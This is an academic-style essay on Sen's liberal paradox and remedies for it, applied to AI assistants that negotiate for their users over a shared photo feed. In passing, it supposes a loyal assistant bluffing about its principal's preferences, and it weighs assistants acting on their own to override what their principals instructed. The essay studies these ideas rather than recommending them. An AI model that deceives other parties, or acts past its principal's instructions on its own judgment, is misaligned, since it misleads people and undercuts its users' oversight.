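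Sen hoped people would change, rather than the rules. Saari and Petron quote his suggestion that liberty may ultimately depend on "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choice". If Ana and Ben stopped minding each other's photos, both posting would be the best result for each of them. Filtering their instructions would produce the same submitted preferences, but the photos would annoy them just as much as before.

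M. J. Farrell's proposal for Sen's original problem works much like such a filter. As Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Farrell thought that when two outcomes differ only in one person's private affairs, society should treat them as equivalent and leave the choice to that person. All four of Ana and Ben's outcomes would then be equivalent, since we can get from any of them to any other by changing one person's photos at a time. Society would therefore treat an empty feed and a full one as equivalent, even though Ana and Ben each prefer one to the other.

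Farrell admitted that deciding which matters are private would require value judgements and political argument. A developer who limits which instructions an AI assistant accepts makes that decision for everyone who uses it. If Ana appears in the background of one of Ben's beach photos, the developer has to decide whether her assistant may ask his to take the photo down.

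## Which ways of assigning rights avoid the conflict?

Filtering out Ana's and Ben's nosy preferences left both of them at −1. Another approach keeps all of people's preferences and changes what each person may decide. Some proposals of this kind give Ana and Ben the empty feed, which they both prefer to a full one, but take away part of their control over their own photos.

### Nozick's constraints

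Robert Nozick holds that people use their rights before society ranks anything. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick writes that the exercise of rights "fixes some features of the world". Society can then use its ranking to choose among the remaining options.

In Sen's example with one copy of the book, Prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so he removes "Prude reads". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so he removes "no one reads". That leaves only "Lewd reads", although both men prefer "Prude reads" to it. Ana and Ben have the same problem, because each puts their own photos online and the only remaining option is a full feed.

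Nozick's procedure never selects an outcome that is worse for everyone than another *remaining* option. This does some good in matters that nobody controls alone. If Ana and Ben both want the newest photos at the top, society will put them there. Nozick could also say that "Prude reads" was never really available, since Prude was entitled to refuse. That is a fair account of what society may do to Prude, but both men would still be happier with the option he removed. (They could try to exchange their rights by contract, which is a separate remedy.)

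### Gibbard's waivers

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should give up a right when using it would backfire. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of his papers, states the rule exactly. Suppose a person has the right to replace outcome *y* with outcome *x*, and prefers *x*. The rule then works as follows:

1. Start from *x*, which is what she would get by using her right.
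2. Find every outcome that could follow from *x* through a chain of further moves. Each move must be one that everybody prefers, or one that another person prefers and has a right to make.
3. If any of these outcomes, other than *y* itself, is no better for her than *y*, she waives the right. Otherwise she keeps it.

Society then excludes every outcome that conflicts with a right somebody has kept or with the Pareto principle. Gibbard proved that at least one outcome always remains.

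Prude would like to use his right to move from "Prude reads" to "no one reads". But Lewd would then use his own right to read the book, which Prude likes less than reading it himself, so Prude waives his right. Lewd would like to use his right to move from "no one reads" to "Lewd reads". Both men would then prefer to move to "Prude reads", which is Lewd's favourite outcome, so Lewd keeps his right. Lewd's right excludes "no one reads" and the Pareto principle excludes "Lewd reads", so society selects "Prude reads".

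The rule also works for Ana and Ben. If Ana posted to an empty feed, Ben would post too, and she likes a full feed less than an empty one. She therefore waives the right to post first, and Ben does the same. Each keeps the right to post after the other has, because seeing only the other's photos is the worst outcome for them, so posting can't make it worse. These two rights exclude the feeds with only one person's photos, and the Pareto principle excludes the full feed, which leaves the empty one.

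Calling this waiving is a stretch, because nobody asks Prude. The rule takes away his right because the rankings imply that a prudent person in his place would give it up, and he then has to read the book. His right also depends on which other options exist. If Lewd became unable to read the book, Prude's refusal could no longer backfire, so Prude would get his right back. Society would then switch to "no one reads", even though it was not going to choose the option that was removed.

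Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, shows that the conflict is hard to avoid. He considers rules that accept all individual rankings, respect the Pareto principle, and keep the same choice when an unchosen option is removed or when preferences about unavailable options change. If such a rule gives one person a waivable right over even a single pair of outcomes, it cannot give anyone else a full set of such rights.

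### How a bluff can remove a right

Karni uses Gibbard's story of Edwin, Angelina and a judge to show how misreported preferences can deprive someone of a right under Gibbard's rule. Edwin's first choice is to stay single, his second is to marry Angelina, and his last is for her to marry the judge. Angelina's first choice is to marry Edwin, her second is to stay single, and her last is to marry the judge.

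If both report honestly, Edwin keeps his right to stay single, and both remain single. But if Angelina falsely claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, then according to the reports, Edwin's refusal would lead to his last choice. He therefore waives his right and marries her, as she wanted.

Edwin can answer with a lie of his own and claim that he would rather see Angelina marry the judge than marry her himself. He then keeps his right to stay single. If Angelina keeps lying too, she marries the judge under the rule, which she and Edwin both rank last. Karni assumes that everybody else shares Angelina's real preferences, so the judge ranks it last too. The rule was designed to satisfy the Pareto principle, but it does so only for stated preferences, so here it produces an outcome that everyone rejects.

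This is a serious problem for delegated agents, because an assistant that cares only about its principal's interests would bluff whenever bluffing helped. Making assistants more loyal could therefore make Gibbard's rule work worse, unless they also had a duty to report honestly.

### The criticisms by Kelly and Basu

Jerry Kelly thought that people waive their rights too readily under Gibbard's rule. Suppose Mia wants to match Leo's shirt, but she is in blue and he is in white. She would like to change to white, but Leo would then change to blue. If she finds both mismatches equally bad, she ends up no better or worse off than she started. Under Gibbard's rule, she waives her right to change because she gains nothing by using it, but Kelly thought she should keep it because using it does her no harm.

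Suzumura proves that Kelly's version, though it sounds more generous, brings back the impossibility even without the Pareto principle. If Leo also finds both ways of matching equally bad, then in each of the four outcomes one of them has a right to change shirts and no reason to waive it, so the rule excludes all four. Gibbard's original rule avoids this only because Mia and Leo waive their rights in every case, which leaves neither with any protected say over their own shirt.

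Kelly also suggested letting people keep a right if they could repair the damage with a later move, but Suzumura shows that this fails too. He then tries protecting only people with unconditional preferences, and finds that the conflict with the Pareto principle can return once there are three people. He defends Gibbard's stricter version on the practical ground that working out how everyone might respond takes a lot of information, so a right that brings no gain is hardly worth using. Software agents could do the calculation easily, but would still have to learn everyone else's preferences.

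Kaushik Basu objects on strategic grounds. Gekker explains in *On the strategic inconsistency of the meta-rights approach* that the theorem in Basu's *The Right to Give up Rights* (1984) depends on a Nash-type equilibrium, in which people take each other's choices as given. For example, suppose Ana and Ben could each permanently give up the right to post. Ana would do better to keep hers whatever Ben did, so deciding whether to waive the right is the same prisoner's dilemma as deciding whether to post.

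Gekker instead assumes that people form conjectures about how others will respond. Suzumura had explored a similar idea using Howard's theory of metagames, in which each player can predict how the other would react to each choice. If Ana knows that Ben will post whenever she does, she has no reason to post first. For rankings like theirs, Suzumura finds two stable outcomes, an empty feed and a full one. He treats this as a solution because only the empty feed is Pareto-optimal. But the full feed is stable too, so the assistants need something besides prediction to avoid it. When one person wants to match and the other doesn't, he finds no stable outcome.

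Suzumura proves a more positive result for rights limited by John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. Such a limit could stop Ana from posting to an empty feed, because that would reduce the lowest payoff from 0 to −2. It could still let her post after Ben had, because that would raise the lowest payoff from −2 to −1. The result would again be an empty feed, and nobody would have to predict Ben's response. But somebody would have to compare Ana's payoffs with Ben's, which neither Sen's theorem nor Gibbard's rule requires.

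### Fewer rights, or only a right to refuse

Sen's proof depends on two people having rights, so taking away one person's rights removes the cycle. If only Prude has a right, society selects "no one reads", which is Lewd's last choice. If only Lewd has one, society selects "Prude reads", and Prude has no say over his own reading. If only Ana has rights over her photos, the rule selects a feed with her photos alone, which is Ben's worst outcome. None of these outcomes is Pareto-dominated, but in each case one person has no rights.

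Power can also be too concentrated even when nobody is formally a dictator. Suzumura and Yoshihara discuss the *king-maker mechanism*, in which one person names somebody else to choose the outcome. Suppose a moderator names either Ana or Ben to decide what appears in the feed. Whoever is named will choose their favourite outcome, so the result can't be Pareto-dominated. But neither Ana nor Ben can guarantee anything unless the moderator names them.

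A milder change is to let everyone keep only a right to refuse. Prude and Lewd can each refuse to read the book, but neither can insist on reading it. Each man then has a partial veto, which he can use only in favour of "no one reads". Prude uses his, so society selects that outcome. No one forces Lewd to read, but he may well object that he wasn't allowed to.

Veto rights never conflict with the Pareto principle if every veto leads to the same default outcome and the number of outcomes is finite. If no outcome is better than the default for everyone, society can choose the default, which nobody has a right to block. If some outcomes are better than the default for everyone, society can choose one of them that isn't Pareto-dominated. Nobody will want to veto it, because everybody prefers it to the default.

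If the feed is empty by default, Ana and Ben get an empty feed. The drawback is that neither can post without the other's agreement, even when one would be delighted to share a photo and the other would barely notice it.

The veto must apply to the feed as a whole. Suppose Ana and Ben each lose only 0.5 from the other's photos, so that a full feed gives each of them +0.5, but each has to ask the other's permission separately. Each saves 0.5 by refusing the other's request, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse, and each gets 0 instead of +0.5. Separate vetoes thus create the same conflict in reverse, with too few photos instead of too many.

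Neither arrangement is best for every pair of people. If each person gains 1 from posting, letting them control their own photos avoids the conflict when each loses less than 1 from the other's posting, while letting them control each other's photos avoids it when each loses more than that.

### Choosing the rights before using them

If the best way to assign rights depends on people's preferences, somebody has to choose it. Suzumura and Yoshihara model this process in two stages. First, society chooses a game form, which determines what each person may do. Then people play the resulting game and reach a Nash equilibrium.

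In the first stage, people rank each rights system together with the outcome it would produce, so their rankings can reflect whether they have a say as well as what happens. Ana might prefer a full feed she had some control over to an empty one a moderator imposed. A voting procedure then combines everyone's rankings and selects a system.

The model looks for a rights system with three properties:

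- It is *liberal*, meaning that every person has an action that rules out at least one outcome, whatever the others do.
- It has a Nash equilibrium for every possible combination of preferences.
- It is *efficient*, meaning that whatever people's preferences are, at least one equilibrium gives a Pareto-efficient outcome.

Suzumura and Yoshihara prove that such systems exist, using one in which everybody can impose the same fixed outcome, much like the right to refuse. In a simple version for Ana and Ben, each assistant names one of the four possible feeds. If both name the same feed, they get it, and otherwise the feed stays empty. With the original payoffs, the only equilibrium outcome is an empty feed. If Ana and Ben each lost only 0.5 from the other's photos, both assistants could name the full feed, and neither would gain by naming anything else.

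This system counts as liberal because Ana and Ben can each keep the feed empty. But many liberals would object to the label, because Ana can't post a photo without Ben's agreement. The efficiency condition is also weaker than it sounds. In the version with a loss of 0.5, both assistants could name the empty feed, and neither could then improve the outcome alone. Ana and Ben would each get 0 when they could each get +0.5.

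Suzumura and Yoshihara distinguish a *strong* paradox, in which for some combination of preferences every equilibrium is inefficient, from a *weak* one, in which at least one is. Their result removes the strong paradox, but Peleg had already shown that no rights system that gives even two people some power can remove the weak one. Yoshihara's 2003 survey, *Recent Development in Game Theoretic Analysis of Libertarian Rights*, says that the paradox "can be essentially resolved" with game forms, which is true only of the strong version.

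Van Hees's condition of *maximal freedom* is a broader route to an efficient equilibrium. It requires that nobody could have more power without someone else having less, and that only one outcome remains if everyone narrows down the outcome as far as they can. Control over one's own photos doesn't give maximal freedom, because if Ana could see Ben's decision before making hers, she would gain the power to ensure that they always did the same thing, without Ben losing any. Both would still post, however. Van Hees's theorem guarantees only that *some* game with the same distribution of power has an efficient equilibrium.

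Getting society to choose a good rights system is harder than showing that one exists. Suzumura and Yoshihara show that even if people care about their own power as well as outcomes, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's must follow a single person's ranking when it chooses a system. A procedure can avoid this only if everyone except one potential dictator rejects being left powerless, however good the outcome in return.

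The procedure in the proof still favors one person. It ranks systems that leave anyone else powerless at the bottom. It orders the remaining systems by that one person's ranking and uses the others' rankings only to break ties. This satisfies the formal ban on dictatorship, but it is a poor model for how a platform should consult its users.

Under the stronger assumption that people rank rights systems without regard to the outcomes, society can choose one system in advance that remains best whatever people turn out to want. This is relevant to developers, because they have to decide what an assistant may do before they know what its users will ask for.

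These conditions don't settle whose rights should take priority, even when they all hold. In the example of the smoker on the train, neither rule leads to a Pareto-dominated outcome, because each gives one passenger their favourite outcome. The railway therefore has no efficiency reason to prefer either rule, and the choice depends on what people think about the rights themselves.

### Rights based on expertise

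Some rights are based on expertise rather than privacy. For example, a hospital may let the pharmacist decide whether two drugs are safe together. Dietrich and List's *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* extends the liberal paradox to such rights in judgment aggregation, which combines people's opinions on logically connected statements. Li's *A paradox of expert rights in abstract argumentation* does the same for abstract argumentation, which studies which arguments to accept when some attack others. Both papers cite Deb and colleagues.

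The conflict can arise, for example, when two AI agents plan an outdoor concert that can go ahead only if the weather is dry and the stage is ready. One agent is the expert on weather and the other on construction.

| | Will it be dry? | Will the stage be ready? | Can the concert go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather agent** | Yes | No | No |
| **Construction agent** | No | Yes | No |
| **Each expert decides its own subject** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

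Both agents conclude that the concert can't go ahead. But giving each agent the final word on its own subject means accepting that the weather will be dry and the stage will be ready, so the concert can go ahead, contrary to what both concluded.

Nobody in this example has a nosy preference, so restricting preferences wouldn't help. Overruling the unanimous view is also easier to justify here than with Prude and Lewd. Each agent reached its conclusion by relying on its own opinion about a subject the other knows better. If the experts are right about their own subjects, their shared conclusion is wrong. Prude and Lewd, by contrast, aren't mistaken about any fact when they both prefer that Prude read the book.

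### Permissions, consent and loyalty for AI agents

Developers already assign rights when they decide what an agent may do without asking. Several possible rules for Ana's and Ben's assistants correspond closely to the formal proposals:

| Rule for the assistants | Closest formal remedy | Resulting feed |
|---|---|---|
| Each may post only its own principal's photos | Nozick's constraints | Full, −1 each |
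| Each gives up posting when it would backfire | Gibbard's waivers | Empty, 0 each, if a common rule applies the waivers to honest reports |
| Nothing goes online unless both agree on the whole feed | Right to refuse | Empty, 0 each |

The rule in the top row is a *permission scope*, a list of actions an agent may take. A scope might let an assistant read a calendar or spend up to $50. Like Nozick's constraints, it removes options before the agent looks for the best one. This prevents Ana's assistant from deleting Ben's photos, but the assistant wouldn't have done that even without the scope.

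A scope that banned all posting would give Ana and Ben an empty feed. But neither would choose it for their own assistant, so somebody with authority over both would have to impose it. A settings page where users choose their own permissions therefore won't solve the problem.

Joint consent is better suited to things that belong to two people, such as a shared bank account. It would also settle what happens when Ana appears in the background of one of Ben's beach photos, since the photo would stay offline until both agreed. In larger groups, a refusal does more harm. Suppose 22 friends each gain 1 from posting and lose 0.01 for every other person who posts. If they all post, each ends up with 0.79. A new member who hated all photos could keep the feed empty by refusing consent.

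One could require only some people's consent instead of everyone's. Suzumura and Yoshihara mention work by Samet and Schmeidler on *consent rules*, a family of voting rules that includes a liberal rule. Requiring fewer people to consent would stop one person from blocking all the others, but it would also let the group post something that an objector had good reason to keep private.

Proposals for *AI loyalty* would require AI systems to put their users' interests first, much as a lawyer must serve a client. This would help prevent real abuses, such as a company building a shopping assistant that favours its own products. But a loyalty duty leaves existing rights unchanged and ensures that each agent uses them for its principal. Its effect is closest to that of Nozick's constraints, under which both sets of photos go online.

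Proposals for *agent advocates* focus on who controls the agent. Under these proposals, users would have agents that represent them instead of the platform. This resembles Suzumura and Yoshihara's requirement that everyone have some effective power, and it would guard against a platform acting as king-maker. But if Ana and Ben each had an advocate, both advocates could still post.

A loyalty duty could allow an assistant to give up a right when that served its principal better, which would bring it closer to Gibbard's rule. But an assistant usually can't serve its principal this way by acting alone. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. If Prude's assistant gives up his right and opens Prude's copy, Lewd's assistant will still open Lewd's, and Prude will get his worst outcome. Opening Prude's copy would serve him well only if his assistant could first make sure that Lewd's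 stayed closed.

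## Should a unanimous stated preference always prevail?

The remedies so far changed which preferences people may have or what each person may decide. The remaining condition in Sen's theorem is the Pareto principle, which requires society to satisfy any preference that everyone shares. The principle is open to objection, even though nobody seems to be in a position to complain when it is followed. People can share a wish that they wouldn't want society to act on, and what they tell their agents isn't always what they want.

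### Preferences that people don't want to count

In 1976, Sen distinguished having a preference from wanting society to count it. You might hate your brother's new beard and still think your opinion should carry no weight in whether he keeps it. Under Sen's *conditional Pareto principle*, a shared preference binds society only if everyone also wants it to count.

Gotoh and colleagues explain the remedy using Suzumura's description of a "liberal individual", who wants a preference to count only if it is compatible with what other people prefer in their own protected spheres. If Prude is liberal in this sense, he doesn't ask society to count his preference for reading the book himself over letting Lewd read it, because that preference would form a cycle with the ones the two men's rights protect. Both men still prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, but society no longer has to follow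 that shared preference, and Lewd reads it. The outcome is the same if Lewd is the liberal one.

If everyone's rights fit into a single consistent order of outcomes, one liberal person is enough to resolve the conflict between those rights and unanimous preferences, however large the group. The liberal person wants their own preferences to count only where they fit that order. A unanimous preference counts only if everyone, including the liberal person, wants it to count, so any that counts must also fit the order, and society can adopt the order as its ranking. This remedy doesn't help Mia and Leo, because their rights over their shirts form a cycle even without the Pareto principle.

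For Ana and Ben, the remedy results in the full feed. If Ana is liberal, she doesn't want her preference for an empty feed to count against Ben's wish to post. Both sets of photos go online, and she and Ben get −1 each. So the remedy removes the contradiction between Sen's conditions but not the loss. Unlike an assistant that refuses nosy instructions, it lets Ana decide whether her preference counts, and her dislike of Ben's photos stays on record. Her assistant could ask her at the start which wishes should count, much as Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's *Project Deal* about what they wanted to buy and sell before agents traded on their behalf.

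The circle returns if Prude and Lewd both insist on their shared wish, so at least one of them has to hold back. Holding back leaves both men with an outcome they like less than "Prude reads". A loyal assistant would have no reason to accept that outcome unless its principal told it to.

One can reply that Sen was describing what people who respect each other's rights would want, not predicting that everyone will respect them. His remedy also asks for less than the restrictions on preferences discussed earlier. Prude can still hate the idea of Lewd having the book, and nobody else has to set any preference aside. But one liberal person is enough only because the Pareto principle requires unanimity. In a group of a thousand, one liberal member would remove the formal conflict, and the other 999 might still be left with a result they would all like to change.

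### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Sometimes people agree on an option only because their tastes and beliefs both differ, and the two differences cancel out. This is called *spurious unanimity*.

Suppose Iris and Jack own a café. Iris wants to open every Sunday and Jack never wants to, so they open every other Sunday. A friend suggests that they hire a consultant and do whatever she recommends. Compared with the current arrangement, whoever gets their way would gain 10 and the other would lose 15. Each is 80% sure that the consultant will take their side, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. If their assistants shared their principals' preferences with each other, they would find that both principals want to hire her.

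Either Iris or Jack will be disappointed, and will lose more than the other gains. Hiring her is a good bet for Iris only if the chance of a recommendation to open is above 60%, and for Jack only if it is below 40%, so no single forecast could make them both want to do it. Prude and Lewd's agreement is different because neither of them has to predict anything.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, discuss a test for such cases that builds on earlier work by Billot and Qu. Each person imagines having the other's beliefs, and a shared preference counts only if both would still hold it. With Jack's forecast, Iris would expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10, so their agreement fails the test. The assistants could run this test only if Iris and Jack had described their tastes and forecasts separately, instead of just asking for the consultant to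 be hired.

Failing the test doesn't settle what an assistant should do. Iris and Jack are adults and may gamble if they like. Critch and Russell's rule for shared agents in effect allows such gambles, since it gives more weight over time to whoever predicted better. But both owners should at least know they are betting against each other.

Agreement is harder to interpret when people aren't sure of the probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura study people who find a range of probabilities plausible and who call one option at least as good as another only if that holds at every probability in the range. They reverse the Pareto principle, so that if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either.

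In the paper's example, the politicians Ann and Bob compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. In one possible future the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both put the chance of Ann's good future somewhere between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't call the status quo at least as good. At 20%, Bob expects 10, so he can't either. Under the reversed principle, society then can't either, even though the reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 in both futures. Their agreement is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs.

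Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse enough, the reversed principle lets society give weight to only one person's tastes, unless everyone it gives weight to shares one exact probability. If the principle applies only where people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake, society can give weight to everybody's tastes, but it can't discard beliefs freely. If Ann's range were 60% to 80% and Bob's 20% to 30%, society couldn't plan for 80% alone. It would also have to consider some probability between 30% and 60%.

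In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) keeps the ordinary Pareto principle and lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others. If their tastes are similarly diverse, a planner has to ignore at least one person unless there is a probability that everybody considers most plausible. Even a tiny difference in what people find most plausible can force the planner to ignore someone.

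Spurious unanimity can't occur when outcomes involve no uncertainty, so one response is to apply the Pareto principle only to those outcomes. Nakamura shows that this doesn't help if the planner must also follow each person's preference between options that affect only that person. Suppose Iris and Jack each plan a picnic, and rain insurance is worth buying if the chance of rain is above 50%. Iris thinks the chance is 51% and Jack thinks it is 49%. Following both preferences means insuring her picnic but not his, whereas a planner using a single forecast would insure both or neither.

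Nakamura's version of liberalism lets the planner be indifferent about Jack's private affairs. Sen's condition doesn't, because it requires society to prefer what the decisive person prefers. If the planner also had to meet Sen's condition for everybody, no rule would be left when people's most plausible beliefs differ. Separate assistants avoid this problem because each can use its own principal's forecast, but a shared system needs one forecast for everybody.

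### What people say and what they want

An agent knows its principal's wishes only from instructions and behaviour, and both can mislead it. *Aggregation* calls the gap between behaviour and preferences the *inversion problem*. In one of its examples, a smart pantry infers that someone prefers Doritos because they take them whenever there are any, but the person might prefer healthier food and eat Doritos out of habit. The chapter also mentions studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they got tired. If two flatmates ate crisps at midnight and their shopping assistants learned from this, the assistants would agree to fill the kitchen with crisps, and both flatmates might regret it.

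How well written instructions work depends on how well people write them. Imas, Lee and Misra measured this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Participants wrote one set of instructions for an AI agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it, and these agents haggled with other participants' agents. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

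Each participant's bonus was their average gain from buying and selling, divided by 1,000. Somebody whose agent bought at $19,000 and sold at $20,000 would have gained $3,000 on the purchase and $2,000 on the sale, for a bonus of $2.50. Everybody therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste should not have mattered. But the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Participants' characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Numerical summaries of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency".

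The study measured how much money people made, not whether they agreed. Still, if people struggle to convey a goal as simple as a good price, matching instructions are weak evidence that the people who gave them agree. Rita and Robert might both ask for the cheapest table in town, and their assistants would agree on a canteen that neither diner would choose.

### Exaggerating to an agent that compromises

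People may also misstate their preferences on purpose. Ana has no reason to lie to an assistant that controls only her photos and works only for her. But she could gain by lying if she knows that both assistants will compromise by choosing the feed with the highest total stated payoff.

Suppose Ana and Ben each gain 1 from posting and lose only 0.5 from the other's photos. If both are honest, the full feed has the highest total, and each gets +0.5. Now suppose Ana claims that Ben's photos cost her 3. The stated total is then −1.5 for the full feed and +0.5 for a feed with only her photos, so the assistants post only hers. Ana really gets +1 and Ben gets −0.5. Ben can exaggerate in the same way:

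| | Ben is honest | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana is honest** | Ana +0.5, Ben +0.5 | Ana −0.5, Ben +1 |
| **Ana exaggerates** | Ana +1, Ben −0.5 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Each of them does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, the feed stays empty, although both would rather have a full one. According to their statements, both prefer the empty feed, so the assistants have satisfied a unanimous stated preference and produced a result that both principals reject.

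A cleverer method of compromise can't remove the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule that can select three or more outcomes sometimes rewards a false ranking, unless it always follows one person. Charging people for their influence can make honesty the better choice if they can value photos in money. Each person pays the amount by which their report lowers the other's stated payoff, compared with a feed chosen for the other alone. If Ben is honest, Ana pays 0.5 for an honest report and ends up with 0, but she pays 1.5 for an exaggerated one and ends up with −0.5. She also loses less by being honest if Ben exaggerates. But two honest people each end up with 0 after paying, which is no better for them than an empty feed.

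Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve. They show that the game's equilibria can harm everyone, and they propose mediation as a remedy. But a mediator that added up stated payoffs would face the same exaggerated reports as Ana's and Ben's assistants.

One could also build assistants that look after each other's principals. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) studies a form of altruism in which everyone else acts to give each person the best result they can. With the original loss of 2, this would solve Ana and Ben's problem, because each assistant would withhold its principal's photos to spare the other person. But with a loss of 0.5, both assistants would still withhold the photos, and Ana and Ben would miss the full feed they both prefer.

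Savva and colleagues prove that a designer who doesn't know which case applies cannot, in general, write rules that work in both. If people can have any strict ranking, and the equilibrium outcomes must always match the designer's goal exactly, the only achievable goals that avoid unanimously rejected outcomes are those that always give one fixed person their favourite. With three or more self-interested agents, there are other options, such as the king-maker mechanism. Exact matching for every ranking is a demanding standard, and a platform might settle for less, but even with altruistic agents it still has to find out what people want.

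### What an agent could do about a result everyone rejects

Suppose Ana and Ben have their original preferences, and their assistants are about to create a full feed even though Ana and Ben have both said they would prefer an empty one. If the assistants notice this, they could act on it themselves, report it, or ask more questions.

Acting is the fastest option, which matters when agents make decisions too quickly for anyone to follow. It may also give better results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares kinds of AI help in group negotiations, people preferred an adviser they controlled, but groups gained most when a delegate that acted alone was available. But Ana's assistant can't safely hold back by itself, because Ben's might still post, so the assistants would need a way to commit both sides. They would also need less certainty about the shared preference than Iris and Jack's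 assistants, because Ana and Ben can still post their photos tomorrow.

Reporting back makes sense when the assistants have no way to commit, because Ana and Ben can phone each other or ask the platform to change its rules. The assistants have to describe the whole feed and the alternative, not just ask for approval to post, and they have to do it in time. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), effective oversight requires knowing what a system can do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening before a failure grows. Users who are responsible for an agent but can't do these things risk becoming "liability sponges".

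A report can also reveal too much. Ben may have told his assistant in confidence that he can't stand Ana's photos. *Aggregation* describes Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, under which sharing information is acceptable only if it fits the norms of the setting where people gave it. Ana's assistant could tell her, without explaining why, that an empty feed would suit them both, though she could probably guess the reason.

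Asking again is most useful when the assistant doubts the preference itself. Ana may not want her opinion of Ben's photos to count, and Iris may not know that Jack is expecting the opposite recommendation. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues say that users have to tell an agent, among other things, which preferences it should respect. But people tire of questions. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants generally got simple tasks done with AI agents but were overwhelmed by the amount of communication.

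An assistant should therefore ask questions only when the answer could change what it does. Ana's assistant would learn nothing new by asking whether she dislikes Ben's photos. It could instead ask whether she would keep her own photos offline if Ben did the same. If she said yes, it could offer that arrangement to Ben's assistant.

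## Can the agents bargain their way to a result all prefer?

When Ana's assistant offers to keep her photos offline if Ben's does the same, it is proposing a trade. A theorem in economics gives conditions under which trade among self-interested people leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Ana and Ben's feed doesn't meet one of those conditions, but a contract between their assistants could fix that.

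### A market with no price for Ben's photos

A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which everybody buys the best bundle of goods they can afford and supply equals demand. According to the *first welfare theorem*, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists the conditions the theorem requires. Everything people care about must have a price or an owner. People must take prices as given and always want a little more of something. Any effect people's actions have on others must be priced.

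To see why the theorem holds, suppose that people only swap goods they already own, and that some other distribution of these goods would be better for everyone:

1. Each person's bundle in the better distribution must cost more than the one they bought, or they would have bought it instead.
2. So all the better bundles together cost more than all the bundles people bought.
3. But both distributions contain the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, which is a contradiction.

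Step 1 fails for Ana and Ben. An empty feed would be better for Ana than a full one and would cost her nothing, but she couldn't have bought it, because Ben's photos aren't part of her bundle. Step 1 fails for every nosy preference, since it requires that people care only about what they themselves buy.

Suppose Ben had to buy Ana's permission to post, at a price of 1.5. Posting is worth only 1 to him, so he wouldn't buy it, and Ana wouldn't buy his permission either. The feed would stay empty. But with one buyer and one seller there is no market price, so they would have to negotiate one, and the theorem does not guarantee that they would agree.

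### The theorem with AI delegates

Perrier restates the theorem for economies in which AI systems choose on people's behalf. Society first decides whose welfare counts. A delegate's does not, so efficiency is judged by the welfare of its principal. The equilibrium is then efficient under several further conditions:

- Each delegate has the same objective as its principal, or else a priced correction leads it to choose what the principal would have chosen.
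- Nobody manipulates other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation.
- Prices reflect the quality and origin of goods and who is liable for them.

The proof is the same as before, with the delegate's spending charged to the principal's budget.

Perrier also gives a limit on how much a principal can lose to an imperfect delegate. If the delegate's valuation of any bundle is wrong by at most *d*, the principal loses at most 2*d*. Suppose one basket of groceries is worth $20 to you and another is worth $15. A shopping agent that undervalues the better basket by $3 and overvalues the other by $3 values them at $17 and $18, so it buys the wrong one. You lose $5, which is within the limit of $6.

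If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, although the result may still be efficient. In one of Perrier's examples, AI-generated certificates make fakes indistinguishable from authentic goods, so both sell at a single price. Hadfield and Koh add in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that mistakes by shopping agents can distort prices as well as individual purchases. They think the price distortion disappears if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. The mistakes seem unlikely to be independent if millions of shoppers use the same model.

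None of this helps Ana and Ben. Their assistants have exactly their objectives, so *d* is zero, yet Ana and Ben still get −1 each. In Perrier's model, a person's welfare depends only on their own goods, their own rights and public institutions. This leaves out Ana's dislike of Ben's photos, so neither the restated theorem nor the original applies to their problem.

### Trading rights

If no market exists, the people involved can still make a deal. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is about such deals. *The social cost problem, rights and the (non)empty core* (Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal, 2017) divides the theorem into two claims. The *efficiency thesis* is that people with well-defined property rights will always bargain to an optimal allocation if bargaining costs nothing. The *invariance thesis* is that the outcome doesn't depend on who first held the rights.

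Suppose Ben may post whatever he likes. Ana would pay up to 2 to stop him, and he would accept anything above 1, so they can agree on 1.5. If he instead needs her permission, he would pay at most 1 and she would want at least 2, so he doesn't post. His photos stay offline in both cases, and only the payment differs. If Ana lost only 0.5 from his photos, he would post in both cases. Neither fixed rule from the discussion of rights, free posting or mutual consent, suited every pair of people, but free bargaining could make either rule work.

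Ana and Ben don't need money to make a deal, because each can waive the right to post in exchange for the other doing the same. Both then move from −1 to 0. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, they could likewise agree that only Prude will read it, which is the second choice of both.

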